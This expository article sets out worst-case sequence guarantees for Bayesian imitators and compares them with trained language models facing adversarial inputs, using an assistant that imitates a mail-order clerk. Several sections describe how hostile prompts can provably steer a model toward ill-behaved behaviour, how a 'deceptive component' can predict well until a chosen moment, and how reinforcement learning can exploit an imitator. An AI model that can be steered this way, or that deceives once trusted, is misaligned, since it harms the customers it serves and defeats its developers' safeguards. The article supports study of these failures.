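# Worst-case guarantees for Bayesian imitators and adversarial inputs to trained ones

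## What is a worst-case sequence guarantee, and what is an adversarial input?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying someone who can already do it. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) call the original the demonstrator and the copy the imitator. They define both as policies, which are rules that assign a probability to each possible next action given any history of events. A good imitator's probabilities are close to the demonstrator's. Large language models start out as imitators of this kind, because the first stage of their training teaches them to predict text written mostly by people.

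Two fields of research bear on how far anyone can rely on such a copy. In the theory of sequence prediction, researchers have proved that some idealised predictors keep their total error, measured against a comparison model, below a fixed limit on every possible data sequence. This limit is called a worst-case sequence guarantee. Researchers in machine-learning security study adversarial inputs, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Neural networks trained to imitate people have no proven worst-case sequence guarantee, and well-designed adversarial inputs do make them fail.

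A mail-order firm might train an assistant to answer letters as one particular clerk would. Most of the letters ask for refunds, which the clerk grants, refuses or answers by asking for a receipt. The clerk is not perfectly consistent, so even a perfect copy has to work with probabilities. The clerk would also never do certain things, such as tell one customer another customer's address. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example, a sales representative who emails clients. They chose it because a relationship with a real client cannot start over after a mistake, whereas most earlier theory assumed a situation that resets and repeats.

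### Measuring the error of a copy

The assistant works one step at a time. A letter arrives, the assistant gives a probability to each answer the clerk might write, and the clerk's actual answer then shows how good those probabilities were. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, points out that questions and answers can form a single interleaved sequence in which only the answers need predicting, so theorems about sequences cover this case too. (A reply is itself a sequence of words, and a language model produces it a word fragment at a time. The argument is the same at that finer grain.)

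The usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. If the assistant put the chance of a refund at 1/2 and the clerk granted it, the loss is 1 bit. At 1/4 the loss would have been 2 bits, at 1/1000 about 10, and at zero infinite. Losses add across letters because probabilities multiply. If the predictor gave 1/2 to the first outcome and 1/4 to the second, it gave 1/8 to the pair, for a total loss of 3 bits.

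Part of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose the clerk grants three late claims in four, with no pattern. Even an assistant that assigns exactly this probability loses 0.81 bits per letter on average. An assistant that assigns a probability of one half loses 1 bit. The gap of 0.19 bits is the KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true.

The divergence depends heavily on the order of the two distributions. Suppose an assistant matches the clerk perfectly except that, one time in a hundred, it discloses another customer's address. If the clerk's distribution is the true one, the divergence is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits, because the assistant gives each of the clerk's answers only one per cent less probability than it should. Training on the clerk's past answers reduces this divergence. If the assistant's distribution is the true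 one and the clerk's is the prediction, the divergence is infinite, because the clerk's probability of disclosing an address is zero.

A total loss also means little until one compares it with something. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) defines regret as the predictor's loss minus the loss of an ideal strategy on the same sequence, and keeps the regret on each single sequence apart from expected regret, which averages over sequences. A worst-case sequence guarantee concerns single sequences. For every run of letters and answers,

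total loss of the predictor − total loss of the comparison model ≤ C,

where C is fixed in advance. Nothing restricts the run, so the inequality has to hold for letters nobody expected and for letters somebody wrote out of malice. It is only a comparison, though. If the comparison model itself predicts the clerk badly, a small regret is compatible with a large loss.

### Averaging two models of the clerk

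The Bayes mixture is a predictor with this kind of guarantee. It starts with a class of models, gives each a prior weight (a share of belief before any data arrive), and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. After each outcome, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one. As Hutter stresses, the aim is to predict the next symbol well, which does not require identifying the true model.

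For example, a mixture might contain two models of the clerk, each with a prior weight of one half. The lenient model puts the chance of a refund on a late claim at 90 per cent, and the strict model puts it at 30 per cent. For the first late claim, the mixture predicts a refund with probability 0.6. The clerk grants the refund, so the lenient model's weight rises to 0.75, and the next prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. This time the clerk refuses. The lenient model had assigned a refusal a probability of only 10 per cent, so its weight drops to 0.3, and the prediction for a third claim is 0.48.

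Over the two letters, the mixture gave the actual answers a probability of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is the average of the lenient model's 0.09 and the strict model's 0.21. The mixture's loss was 2.74 bits and the strict model's was 2.25, so the regret is 0.49 bits. The average of two positive numbers is always at least half of each. This is the dominance property, and the general guarantee follows from it.

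Both models may be wrong about the clerk. Much of the theory assumes realizability, meaning that the class of models includes the true demonstrator. This assumption is absurd when the class has only two models. Cohen and colleagues allow the class to contain every program that computes a policy, which makes the assumption easier to accept in theory, but they concede that this is infeasible in many practical settings.

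### Training once and learning throughout

A Bayes mixture never stops learning. Each answer from the clerk shifts the weights, so an error today makes the same error less likely tomorrow. A trained network has a different history. The firm collects a fixed file of old letters and the clerk's replies, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's numerical parameters, its weights, until the average log loss on the file is low. Then the firm puts the network to work and the weights stay as they are. (These weights have nothing to do with the belief weights of a mixture.)

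Developers check the result with another average. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the log loss of the company's models on text held back from training as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the fragment that came next, and 0.8 to 45 per cent. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the evaluation set is a fixed sample from OpenAI's own codebase, on which the company scored 13 models. Such an average shows how well a model predicts text like the sample, but it puts no limit on the loss for any particular input, including one designed to raise it.

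These figures also describe only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that a second stage of reinforcement learning teaches models to solve problems and to behave as helpful and harmless assistants. A commercial assistant is therefore not a pure imitator, unlike the firm's letter-writer, which is trained only to copy the clerk.

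Cohen and colleagues' paper centres on a problem with separating training from use, which is that an imitator's actions change the situations it meets next. A curt reply from the assistant may provoke a furious letter. The clerk never provoked a letter of that kind, so the file has no example of how to answer it. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Ross and Bagnell that bounds the resulting errors. If an imitator errs at a rate ε in the situations the demonstrator meets, its error rate in the situations it brings about itself is at most T²ε, where T is the number of steps in an episode. For a correspondence of ten letters and an ε of one in a thousand, the bound is one in ten.

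Deployed language models are trained once. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a frontier model's weights are frozen at release, that praise or complaints in a chat don't change them, and that its apparent memory is a separate store of notes it can consult. Such notes can help. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen models an external memory and, after each failed task in a simulated bank, one look at the correct sequence of actions. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on single attempts rose from 0.248 to 0.397. The models saw the same tasks four times, which favours a system that keeps notes, and the researchers' own company owns the memory product. More importantly for this section, a measured improvement of this kind doesn't bound the errors that remain.

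One reason to keep the weights frozen is that if a model updated on every user's feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, as Transformer observes. Continual learning protects the firm when the clerk makes the corrections, but it gives the people who write the letters another way to attack the model if the corrections come from them.

### Four assumptions about the letters

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adopts a definition by Goodfellow and colleagues on which an input is adversarial if an attacker deliberately designed it to make the model err. Such a letter may look entirely ordinary. It still counts as adversarial if the attempt fails, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, emphasises. If only successful attacks counted, the error rate on adversarial inputs would be 100 per cent by definition,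 and nobody could use it to compare two systems. A letter can also be unusual without being adversarial. One in a dialect that no earlier customer used is off-distribution because its kind was rare or absent in training, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

What "worst case" means depends on who or what picks the letters.

*Letters from the training distribution.* New letters come from the same source as those in the file. The worst case is a file that happens to misrepresent the clerk's correspondence. A guarantee limits the average error over future letters, so an assistant with an error rate of one in a thousand may still fail every time on a particular letter, if that letter is rare enough.

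In *a limited shift*, the mix of letters changes only within a set limit. If, for example, no kind of letter becomes more than five times as common as it was, an error rate of one in a thousand can rise to at most five in a thousand. The worst case is the most damaging mix within the limit. This calculation gives no bound on errors for kinds of letter that were absent from the file. One can also limit how much each input changes. Much of the research that *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* criticises took an adversarial example to be a slightly altered version of an input the system had handled correctly. The paper objects that these rules miss real security concerns. The clerk's case supports the objection, because a fraudster can write whatever letter he likes.

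An adaptive adversary reads the assistant's earlier replies and uses them to write each new letter. The sequence guarantee covers this setting as long as the clerk also keeps answering every letter and the assistant learns from his answers. The worst case is the worst whole sequence of letters. A limit of 20 bits on the total excess loss allows an excess of 10 bits on each of two letters, which the adversary may choose. On those letters, the assistant gives the clerk's actual answer about a thousandth of the probability that the comparison model gives it. The adversary cannot keep causing such errors indefinitely, because each one uses up part of the 20 bits.

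*An adversary with no later correction* is the hardest of the four situations. The assistant's weights are frozen, and the clerk is no longer there to correct it. An opponent who can try out drafts needs to find only one letter that works, and can then send it a thousand times with the same effect. The worst case is the single worst input. A flaw that affects one possible letter in a trillion hardly matters when letters arrive at random, but it may decide the outcome when someone is searching for it. Only a bound that holds for each letter separately helps here. Such a bound on a forbidden answer would also cover the three easier situations, but a good average in any of them does not carry over to this one.

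### The clerk can be fooled too

Every guarantee of this kind is relative to the demonstrator. The "right answer" to a hostile letter is just the answer the clerk would give. If a forged receipt would persuade the clerk to pay, a perfect imitator pays with the same probability and has zero regret. Likewise, in the safety result of Cohen and colleagues, an event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout stays unlikely when their imitator acts instead. The result does not cover events that the demonstrator would probably have caused. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* makes the corresponding point about vision, where human labels stand in for the truth although people make mistakes and see optical illusions. It also expresses the hope of building machines that are harder to fool than people, but copying people more exactly will not produce such machines.

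Still, the clerk is a demanding standard for a trained network. A page of gibberish might make the assistant disclose addresses, while the clerk would probably reply with a note asking the customer to write again. The ideal guarantee covers such letters because the predictor sees the clerk's note and adjusts. A deployed assistant faces the same opponent but doesn't see the note. We still need to know which guarantee can replace the ideal one for such an imitator, and under which of the four assumptions about its letters.

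## What does a Bayes mixture guarantee on every sequence?

With two models of the clerk, each weighted one half, the mixture could never fall more than one bit behind either of them. The same argument works for any number of models, even infinitely many, as long as one can put them in a list and their weights add up to at most one. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, writes the mixture's probability for a whole sequence x as

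ξ(x) = the sum, over all components ν, of w(ν) × ν(x),

where w(ν) is the prior weight of the component ν, and ν(x) is the probability it gives to the whole sequence. No term in this sum is negative, so dropping all the terms but one can only make it smaller. Therefore

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) × ν(x), for every component ν and every sequence x.

This is the dominance inequality. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns it into a bound on regret:

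loss of the mixture on x ≤ loss of ν on x + log(1/w(ν)).

The formula applies to whole sequences, whereas the mixture predicts one outcome at a time. The two agree because the mixture updates its weights as it goes, so that after the sequence x, the weight of ν is w(ν) × ν(x) / ξ(x). Averaging the components' next predictions with the current weights at each step, then multiplying these averages along x, gives ξ(x).

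The formula for the weights also shows that the mixture's regret against ν is exactly the logarithm of the factor by which the weight of ν has grown. In the example of the two late claims, the strict model's weight rose from 0.5 to 0.7, a factor of 1.4, and log₂ 1.4 is the 0.49 bits of regret found there. No weight can exceed one, so a weight that starts at w can grow by a factor of at most 1/w.

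If the component that predicts the clerk best has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the mixture's allowance against it is 20 bits in total, however long the sequence. That is 0.002 bits per letter over ten thousand letters, and 0.00002 over a million. A million equally weighted models would each have roughly this weight, and doubling their number would add only one bit to the allowance. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the demonstrator picks restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. She is described by twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, which gives 531,441 models. With equal weights, the allowance would be about 19 bits.

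An allowance of 20 bits is optimistic for a real clerk. If the class contains every computable model, a standard choice of weight is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the model. The allowance is then K bits. If the shortest program for a model of the clerk is a megabyte long, the allowance is eight million bits, enough for an excess of one bit on each of the first eight million answers.

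The allowance is also a net figure. If the component first falls 5 bits behind the mixture, the mixture can then lose 25 bits to it before reaching the limit.

### Any letters, provided that the clerk answers

The derivation holds wherever the sequence came from, and in imitation the letters can likewise come from any source. The models in the set-up of Cohen and colleagues are policies, so they give probabilities to the demonstrator's actions but not to the observations, and their weights change only when the demonstrator acts. For the assistant, ν(x) becomes the product of the probabilities that ν gives to the clerk's answers, conditioned on the letters. The allowance is therefore still 20 bits even if an adaptive adversary writes the letters.

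The guarantee covers only the letters that the clerk answers. A letter he never answers adds no factor to the product, so it changes no weights and no loss is counted for it. If the assistant deals with 900 letters alone and the clerk answers another 100, the 20-bit bound applies only to those 100.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) instead builds the mixture from models that predict the letters as well as the answers. Dominance still holds, but it limits the total loss on letters and answers together. A component is therefore a useful comparison only if it accurately predicts both the clerk and everyone who writes to the firm. Such a component requires a longer program, so it has a lower weight and a larger allowance.

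### Solomonoff's theorem

A bound on regret doesn't say that the mixture's probabilities are close to the true ones. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of prediction by program length, proved a result of that kind in 1978. His mixture, usually written M, combines every probability model that a program can approximate from below, with higher weights for models that have shorter programs. Suppose that a computable source μ generates a sequence of bits. Then, in the form that Hutter and Muchnik (2006) give in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*,

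the expected sum, over all steps, of (M's probability of a 0 − μ's probability of a 0)² ≤ ½ ln(1/w(μ)).

The expectation is an average over the sequences that μ might produce. For a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the right-hand side is 6.93. However long the sequence is, M is therefore wrong by 0.1 or more on at most 693 steps on average, and by 0.3 or more on at most 77.

The theorem follows from dominance in two steps. First, the regret against μ, averaged over sequences drawn from μ, equals the sum of the expected KL divergences at each step, with μ as the true distribution. Dominance bounds this sum by ln(1/w) nats. Second, when there are two possible outcomes, the squared difference between the probabilities that two distributions give an outcome is at most half their KL divergence.

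The regret bound holds on every sequence, but it compares the mixture only with its own components. Solomonoff's theorem compares the mixture with the true distribution, but it holds only on average over sequences drawn from that distribution, and only if that distribution is one of the components.

Suppose the clerk grants three late claims in four at random and happens to refuse thirty in a row. The mixture will probably shift its weight to stricter models, and its predictions will move far from the true 75 per cent. Solomonoff's theorem still holds because such a run has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and hardly affects the average. The regret bound applies to the run itself, but it guarantees little there because the true model loses 60 bits on those refusals.

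The risk of errors much bigger than the average is small. Hutter and Muchnik measure the distance between two predictions by the Hellinger distance, the sum over outcomes of the squared difference between the square roots of their probabilities. They prove that, under the true source, the total distance exceeds ln(1/w) + c with a probability of at most e to the power −c/2. At a weight of 2⁻²⁰, ln(1/w) is 13.86, so with c = 10 the probability of a total above 23.86 is below 0.7 per cent.

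Averaging is unnecessary when the source has no randomness. The true model of a clerk who follows a fixed rule has zero loss, so the mixture's loss is at most 20 bits on the sequence that occurs. Hutter's example is the digits of π. After the first few, M predicts each further digit with high probability.

### A random sequence on which the predictions never settle

Solomonoff's theorem implies that M's predictions converge to those of the true source with probability one, because an infinite sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink to zero. Convergence can still fail on sequences with a combined probability of zero. Some of these are obviously atypical, such as a fair coin landing heads forever, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they all are.

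Martin-Löf's definition of randomness makes this hope precise. A sequence is random in his sense, relative to a source, if it passes every effective statistical test, including the law of large numbers. Equivalently, M's probability for every initial segment of the sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the source's. Hutter and Muchnik showed that the hope fails for at least some universal mixtures, meaning mixtures that dominate every model in Solomonoff's class.

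The counterexample uses a fair coin and a sequence α of 0s and 1s. At step n, α takes a 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and otherwise takes a 1. M then never gives an initial segment of α a higher probability than the coin does, so α is random. A new component spreads its probability evenly over the strings that precede α in dictionary order. Wherever α has a 0, putting a 1 there instead would give a string that comes after α, so this component predicts the 0 with certainty. Mixing eight parts of this component with one part of M gives another universal mixture. Whenever α has a 0 followed by a 1, the new mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least two thirds, although the correct probability is one half. In a random sequence this happens at a quarter of all positions, so the error recurs for ever.

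The regret bound still holds. At each of those positions, the new mixture beats the coin by at least 0.4 bits. Since α is random, the mixture's total advantage over the coin must stay below a fixed limit, so it has to lose as much at other positions. Its total loss stays close to the coin's even though its individual predictions never converge.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that every universal mixture over Solomonoff's class fails on some random sequence of coin flips, so no choice of weights avoids the problem. Saarinen's (2025) master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended the original counterexample to any computable source whose probability for each bit stays at least a fixed distance from zero and one.

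This matters little for the mail-order firm, because no program can produce α. Lattimore and Hutter note that computing it would require a solution to the halting problem. They also cite a proof that convergence holds on all sequences that pass a stricter set of tests. Hutter and Muchnik construct a predictor that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, although it isn't universal and they could not establish how fast it converges. But the counterexample means that "with probability one" in Solomonoff's theorem cannot be strengthened to "on every random sequence".

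### An opponent who picks the less likely bit

An opponent who controls the outcomes themselves can do far more damage. Suppose he looks at the mixture's prediction and always produces the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. That probability is at most one half, so the mixture loses at least one bit at every step. After 1,000 steps it has lost at least 1,000 bits, which is no better than assigning probability one half to every outcome.

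The regret bound still holds, so every component with a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ has lost at least 980 bits on the same sequence. The mixture's loss is close to its best component's only because all the components predict the sequence badly.

Someone who only writes letters to the firm cannot do this, because the clerk chooses the answers. He can at most pick letters whose answers are hard to predict. If the class contains the true model of the clerk, the mixture's total loss exceeds the loss due to the clerk's own inconsistency by at most the allowance.

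The same opponent can be used to prove that no program can compute Solomonoff's mixture, M. Suppose a program could compute M's predictions. A second program could then call the first and print the less likely bit each time. Its output would be a computable sequence, so the class would contain a model that predicts it perfectly. By dominance, M's total loss would then stay below a fixed number. But M loses at least one bit at every step, which is a contradiction. Hutter and Muchnik use this argument, with a small correction for rounding, to show that no computable predictor dominates every computable source. Hutter explains that M can only be approximated from below, meaning that a program can produce better and better lower bounds on its probabilities, but no program can work out how close they are.

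A smaller class removes this obstacle. Cohen and colleagues point out that their imitator becomes computable if the class contains only linear-time programs. The opponent's program is then computable too, but it cannot be in the class, because including it would bring back the contradiction. So every computable mixture has an opponent whose behaviour is perfectly regular but which none of the mixture's components predicts well. This is one reason to study properties such as calibration, which a predictor can have even if none of its components is right.

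### Twenty bits on one letter

The bound limits the total excess but not when it occurs. Suppose that one model of the clerk has nearly all the weight and a second has 2⁻²⁰. They make the same predictions for every letter until the first late claim in December, so their weights don't change before then. For that claim, the first model gives probability 1 to a refund and the second gives probability 1 to a refusal. The mixture therefore gives a refusal a probability of about one in a million. If the clerk refuses, the mixture loses 20 bits on that single letter.

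The loss also leaves the second model with all the weight, so the mixture cannot fall any further behind it, in that December or any later one. But the mixture was almost certain of the wrong answer, and its thousands of good predictions before the claim gave no sign that this would happen.

Pairs like this are unavoidable in a rich class. Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper uses a general way to construct them. For any model and any event that has not happened yet, there is a program that copies the model until the event occurs and then does something else. If this program is 30 bits longer than the original, its prior weight is smaller by a factor of about a billion. The two models make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of data up to then changes that factor. A deceptive component can likewise predict well until a moment it selects and then behave differently.

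### A floor under the clerk's answers, but no ceiling on others

Dominance requires the mixture to give any sequence of answers at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that the true model gives it, so the mixture cannot keep giving low probability to answers the clerk regularly gives. But the true model gives probability zero to anything the clerk would never do, such as disclosing a customer's address. The inequality then requires only that the mixture's probability be at least zero, which is always true. On the first letter, models that disclose addresses could hold all the weight except the true model's 2⁻²⁰.

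Even after a long run of accurate predictions, the mixture M can overestimate the probability of a rare act by a large factor. Hutter and Muchnik consider a source that produces a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³) and otherwise a 0. The chance that it never produces a 1 is 45 per cent. After n zeros in a row, M's probability for a 1 is at least of the order of 1/n². At step 1,000 the true probability is one in two billion, while M's is of the order of one in a million or more. The ratio between them grows without limit, but M still converges to the true probability because both shrink to zero. The overestimate may matter a great deal if the act does serious damage each time, though it would hardly matter for a harmless act.

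The expected sum of the disclosure probabilities over all letters is limited, as long as the clerk keeps answering and the class contains his true model. Any probability that the mixture gives to a disclosure is probability it doesn't give to the answers the clerk might write. If it gives a disclosure probability p, its expected excess loss on that letter is at least p nats. The expected excess loss over all letters is at most ln(1/w), or 13.86 nats, so the expected sum of the disclosure probabilities is at most 13.86. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply to every letter by sampling from the mixture, while the firm sends the clerk's reply and the assistant learns from it. Over all time, the expected number of drafts that disclose an address is at most 14. The bound doesn't guarantee that these drafts are spread evenly over time, and whoever writes the letters can influence when they occur.

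This one-sidedness matters more when a second system searches for high-scoring behaviour. During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a language model for departing from the imitator it started as. Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper shows why a model can be close to the imitator without being close to the person imitated. Suppose that the imitator and the new model both disclose an address one time in a hundred, which the clerk never does. The divergence between the imitator and the new model is zero, and the imitator is close to the clerk when the clerk's distribution is treated as the true one. But the new model's divergence from the clerk is infinite when the new model's distribution is treated as the true one, as in the earlier example.

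Their main theorem makes this worse for the ideal imitator. After an unprecedented event, a policy that scores almost as high as possible can stay within a limited divergence of the imitator, however cautious the demonstrator was. The limit depends on how short a program can describe the event, the goal and one further number, and not directly on how much the imitator has learned. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and they prove that this improvement is extremely slow. They also fine-tuned a system against Mixtral-8x7B, an ordinary language model, and found that it exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic. Mixtral is not a Bayes mixture, so the experiment makes the theoretical worry more plausible for trained networks but does not establish it.

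## Can an ideal Bayesian imitator be steered by what it reads?

The guarantees so far concern a mixture that learns only from the clerk's answers. If the components also assign probabilities to the letters, the letters change the weights too. Whoever writes the letters can then choose which components gain weight, even if the Bayesian inference is exact.

Suppose the firm has too few replies from its own clerk and adds correspondence from the whole mail-order trade. Most of the added replies come from careful clerks, but a few come from careless ones who gave addresses to anybody who asked. An ideal predictor of this file is a mixture over whole correspondences, letters and replies together. Sorting its components into two groups gives

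P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊,

where P₋ is the ill-behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the prior weight of P₋. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from this equation. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, describes how far a prompt (the text a model reads before it writes) can change the model's behaviour. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives

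odds of P₋ against P₊ = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

Text that is more typical of the careless clerks' correspondence raises these odds, whoever wrote it.

### How much text the theorem requires

Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and measure a model's behaviour by the average score of the next sentence it would write. They make two assumptions about the ill-behaved component. Its average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever text came before. It also stays distinguishable from the well-behaved one: in text drawn from P₋, each further sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats on average, however long the text already is. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Then for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and a sufficient length is

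(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences.

The proof adds up the evidence for P₋ in a text s of k sentences. If s is drawn from P₋, the expected logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) is more than kβ. At least one such text must reach the average, so it multiplies the odds of P₋ against P₊ by more than e^(kβ). Once P₋ has nearly all the weight, the mixture's output distribution is almost identical to P₋. The terms with ε and 4 cover the extra text needed to raise P₋ from even odds to nearly all the weight.

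If the ill-behaved component has a prior weight of one in a million and each sentence gives β = 0.5 nats of evidence for it, about 28 sentences bring the two components to even odds, since the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. The ill-behaved component still has only about 0.1 per cent of the weight after 14 sentences and about 2 per cent after 20, but it has more than 98 per cent after 36. Making it a thousand times rarer adds only 14 sentences. Wolf and colleagues also consider a system that drafts n replies and sends the one with the best score. This adds log(n)/β sentences to the length, or about nine for 100 drafts.

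The mixture's regret against P₋ is also at most 13.8 nats. On a long text typical of the careless clerks, the mixture can stay within this bound only by coming to predict as P₋ does, because a predictor that kept predicting as P₊ does would exceed it after about 28 sentences. The steering therefore follows from dominance, and no exact Bayes mixture over correspondences can avoid it while P₋ has a positive weight. A mixture over a class that contains every computable model gives a positive weight to every computable kind of bad behaviour.

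Wolf and colleagues summarise their theorem as covering any behaviour that the model has a positive probability of showing, but its assumptions exclude some of these behaviours. Suppose each of a clerk's replies has a one in a hundred chance of being rude, independently of everything else. Rudeness has a positive probability, but no letter to him makes it more likely. One can still split his correspondence by whether the first reply is rude, but later replies have the same probabilities in both parts, so the parts don't stay distinguishable. The theorem needs something like a second author whose writing remains distinguishable from the first author's however long the text gets.

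Each sentence may also supply less evidence as the text gets longer. If the k-th sentence supplies 0.5/√k nats, reaching even odds takes about 210 sentences. If it supplies 0.5/k, reaching them takes more than 500 billion. Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem still holds, but with longer prompts, if the evidence per sentence falls more slowly than 1/k. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a similar slowing accumulation of evidence to language models with seven to nine billion parameters.

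### Perhaps the imitation is accurate

The mixture has arguably made no mistake. If a correspondence reads like a careless clerk's, a careless clerk probably wrote the next reply too, and a predictor that ignored this evidence would predict the file less accurately. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a model trained on many agents is correct to treat an agent's actions as evidence of which agent is acting. On this view, the demonstrator is a population that the mixture imitates faithfully, and the firm's mistake was choosing to imitate a population when it wanted one clerk.

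This is right about the inference, so better inference would not help the firm. The firm needs every new letter answered as its own clerk would answer it. Suppose a careless clerk wrote 1 per cent of the replies in the file and dealt mostly with trade customers, so that a trade letter is 20 times as likely in his correspondence as in the others'. A trade letter then raises his weight from 1 to 17 per cent. That is the correct probability that he answered such a letter in the past, but who used to deal with trade customers is irrelevant to how the firm wants new trade letters answered.

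The reply is also weaker for text that nobody in the population would have written. Both components may give a hostile letter a tiny probability, but the new weights depend only on the ratio of those probabilities. If the file contains nothing similar, we can't use it to judge whether the resulting imitation is accurate.

### Counting only the clerk's answers

Cohen and colleagues define the target of imitation more narrowly. Their components all model one demonstrator, and the weights change only in response to actions that the history records as his. Text from an outsider, such as a letter, therefore does not change the weights, however long it is, and cannot change who is being imitated.

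The letter still affects the reply, because each policy takes the whole history as its input. But if a component with a weight of one in a million discloses an address whenever a letter has a certain feature, under this rule it adds at most one in a million to the probability of a disclosure, on any letter. In the mixture over correspondences, 36 sentences could raise an equally rare component's weight to 98 per cent. However, the limit applies to each component separately. Many components may disclose addresses in reply to an unfamiliar kind of letter, and their combined weight can be large until the clerk has answered something similar.

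An outsider also has some influence over the evidence, since he can choose which questions the clerk answers. If the class contains the clerk's true policy, he cannot use this choice to mislead the imitator on average. Whatever letter he sends, the clerk's answer changes the log odds of the true policy against a rival by an expected amount equal to a KL divergence, with the clerk's distribution as the true one. That amount is never negative. (The imitator that Cohen and colleagues build on this rule also consults the demonstrator when its leading models disagree, but the rule has these properties without that.)

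A mixture over correspondences would be just as hard to steer with letters if all its components gave the letters the same probabilities, because the letters' factors would then cancel in the posterior. Letters are evidence about the clerk only when the components associate certain letters with certain clerks. Such associations do exist in trade-wide correspondence, and a good predictor has to learn them.

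The rule of Cohen and colleagues therefore requires replies from one known demonstrator and a reliable record of who wrote what. If a customer's letter quotes the clerk, the record must treat the quotation as part of the letter. Crediting it to the clerk would make the customer's text count as evidence. Language models learn from web text, which has many authors and rarely comes with such a record.

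### Mistaking a guess for the clerk's knowledge

Under the rule of Cohen and colleagues, the imitator's own actions don't change the weights either. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* what goes wrong if they do. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew. When the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of one half and, once the expert has picked one, correctly predicts the prize with certainty. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random, treats the pick as if it were the expert's, and again predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is now one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

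The mail-order clerk might look up each parcel in a database that the assistant cannot see. He writes that a parcel is lost only when it is, and then always pays a refund. If half the parcels in the file were lost, the assistant writes "your parcel is lost" half the time, as a guess. It then treats its own sentence as evidence that the parcel is lost, and grants the refund. Douglas and colleagues describe a language model that can't determine who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then repeats the name with confidence because the text now contains it.

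The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a) in the mathematics of causality. For a hidden fact θ, an action a and a result o, the two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take the action if θ were true. The expert's choice is evidence about θ because it reflects what he knew, but when the model chooses the action itself, only the result is evidence.

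Ortega and colleagues show the effect with a gambling machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows the best arm and picks it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. If an imitator counts its own picks as the expert's, each pick multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is best, against any one other arm, by 6 (0.6/0.1). A failure to pay then cuts those odds to a third, which still leaves them doubled, so the imitator becomes more confident in an arm that has just failed. In three runs of 20 rounds, this imitator settled on a wrong arm twice. An imitator that treated its picks as interventions was playing mainly the best arm by the end of all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the doubling explains why the first imitator can settle on a wrong arm.

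A model can sometimes condition on its own output without error. If the assistant invents both sides of a correspondence, continuing from its own earlier sentences reproduces the distribution of the file exactly. The error requires a hidden fact outside the text, such as the state of a real parcel. Ortega and colleagues note that the error becomes negligible when the observations reveal enough about that fact, as they would if the assistant could read the database. The rule of Cohen and colleagues does not solve the database problem by itself, because they define a policy as a function of the shared history, which excludes a clerk who consults records the imitator never sees.

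In a conversation, counting the model's own output can even protect the firm. Wolf and colleagues prove a multi-turn version of their theorem, under stronger assumptions, in which the amount of hostile text that suffices grows with the length of the model's replies. Each well-behaved reply counts as evidence for P₊ that the user has to outweigh.

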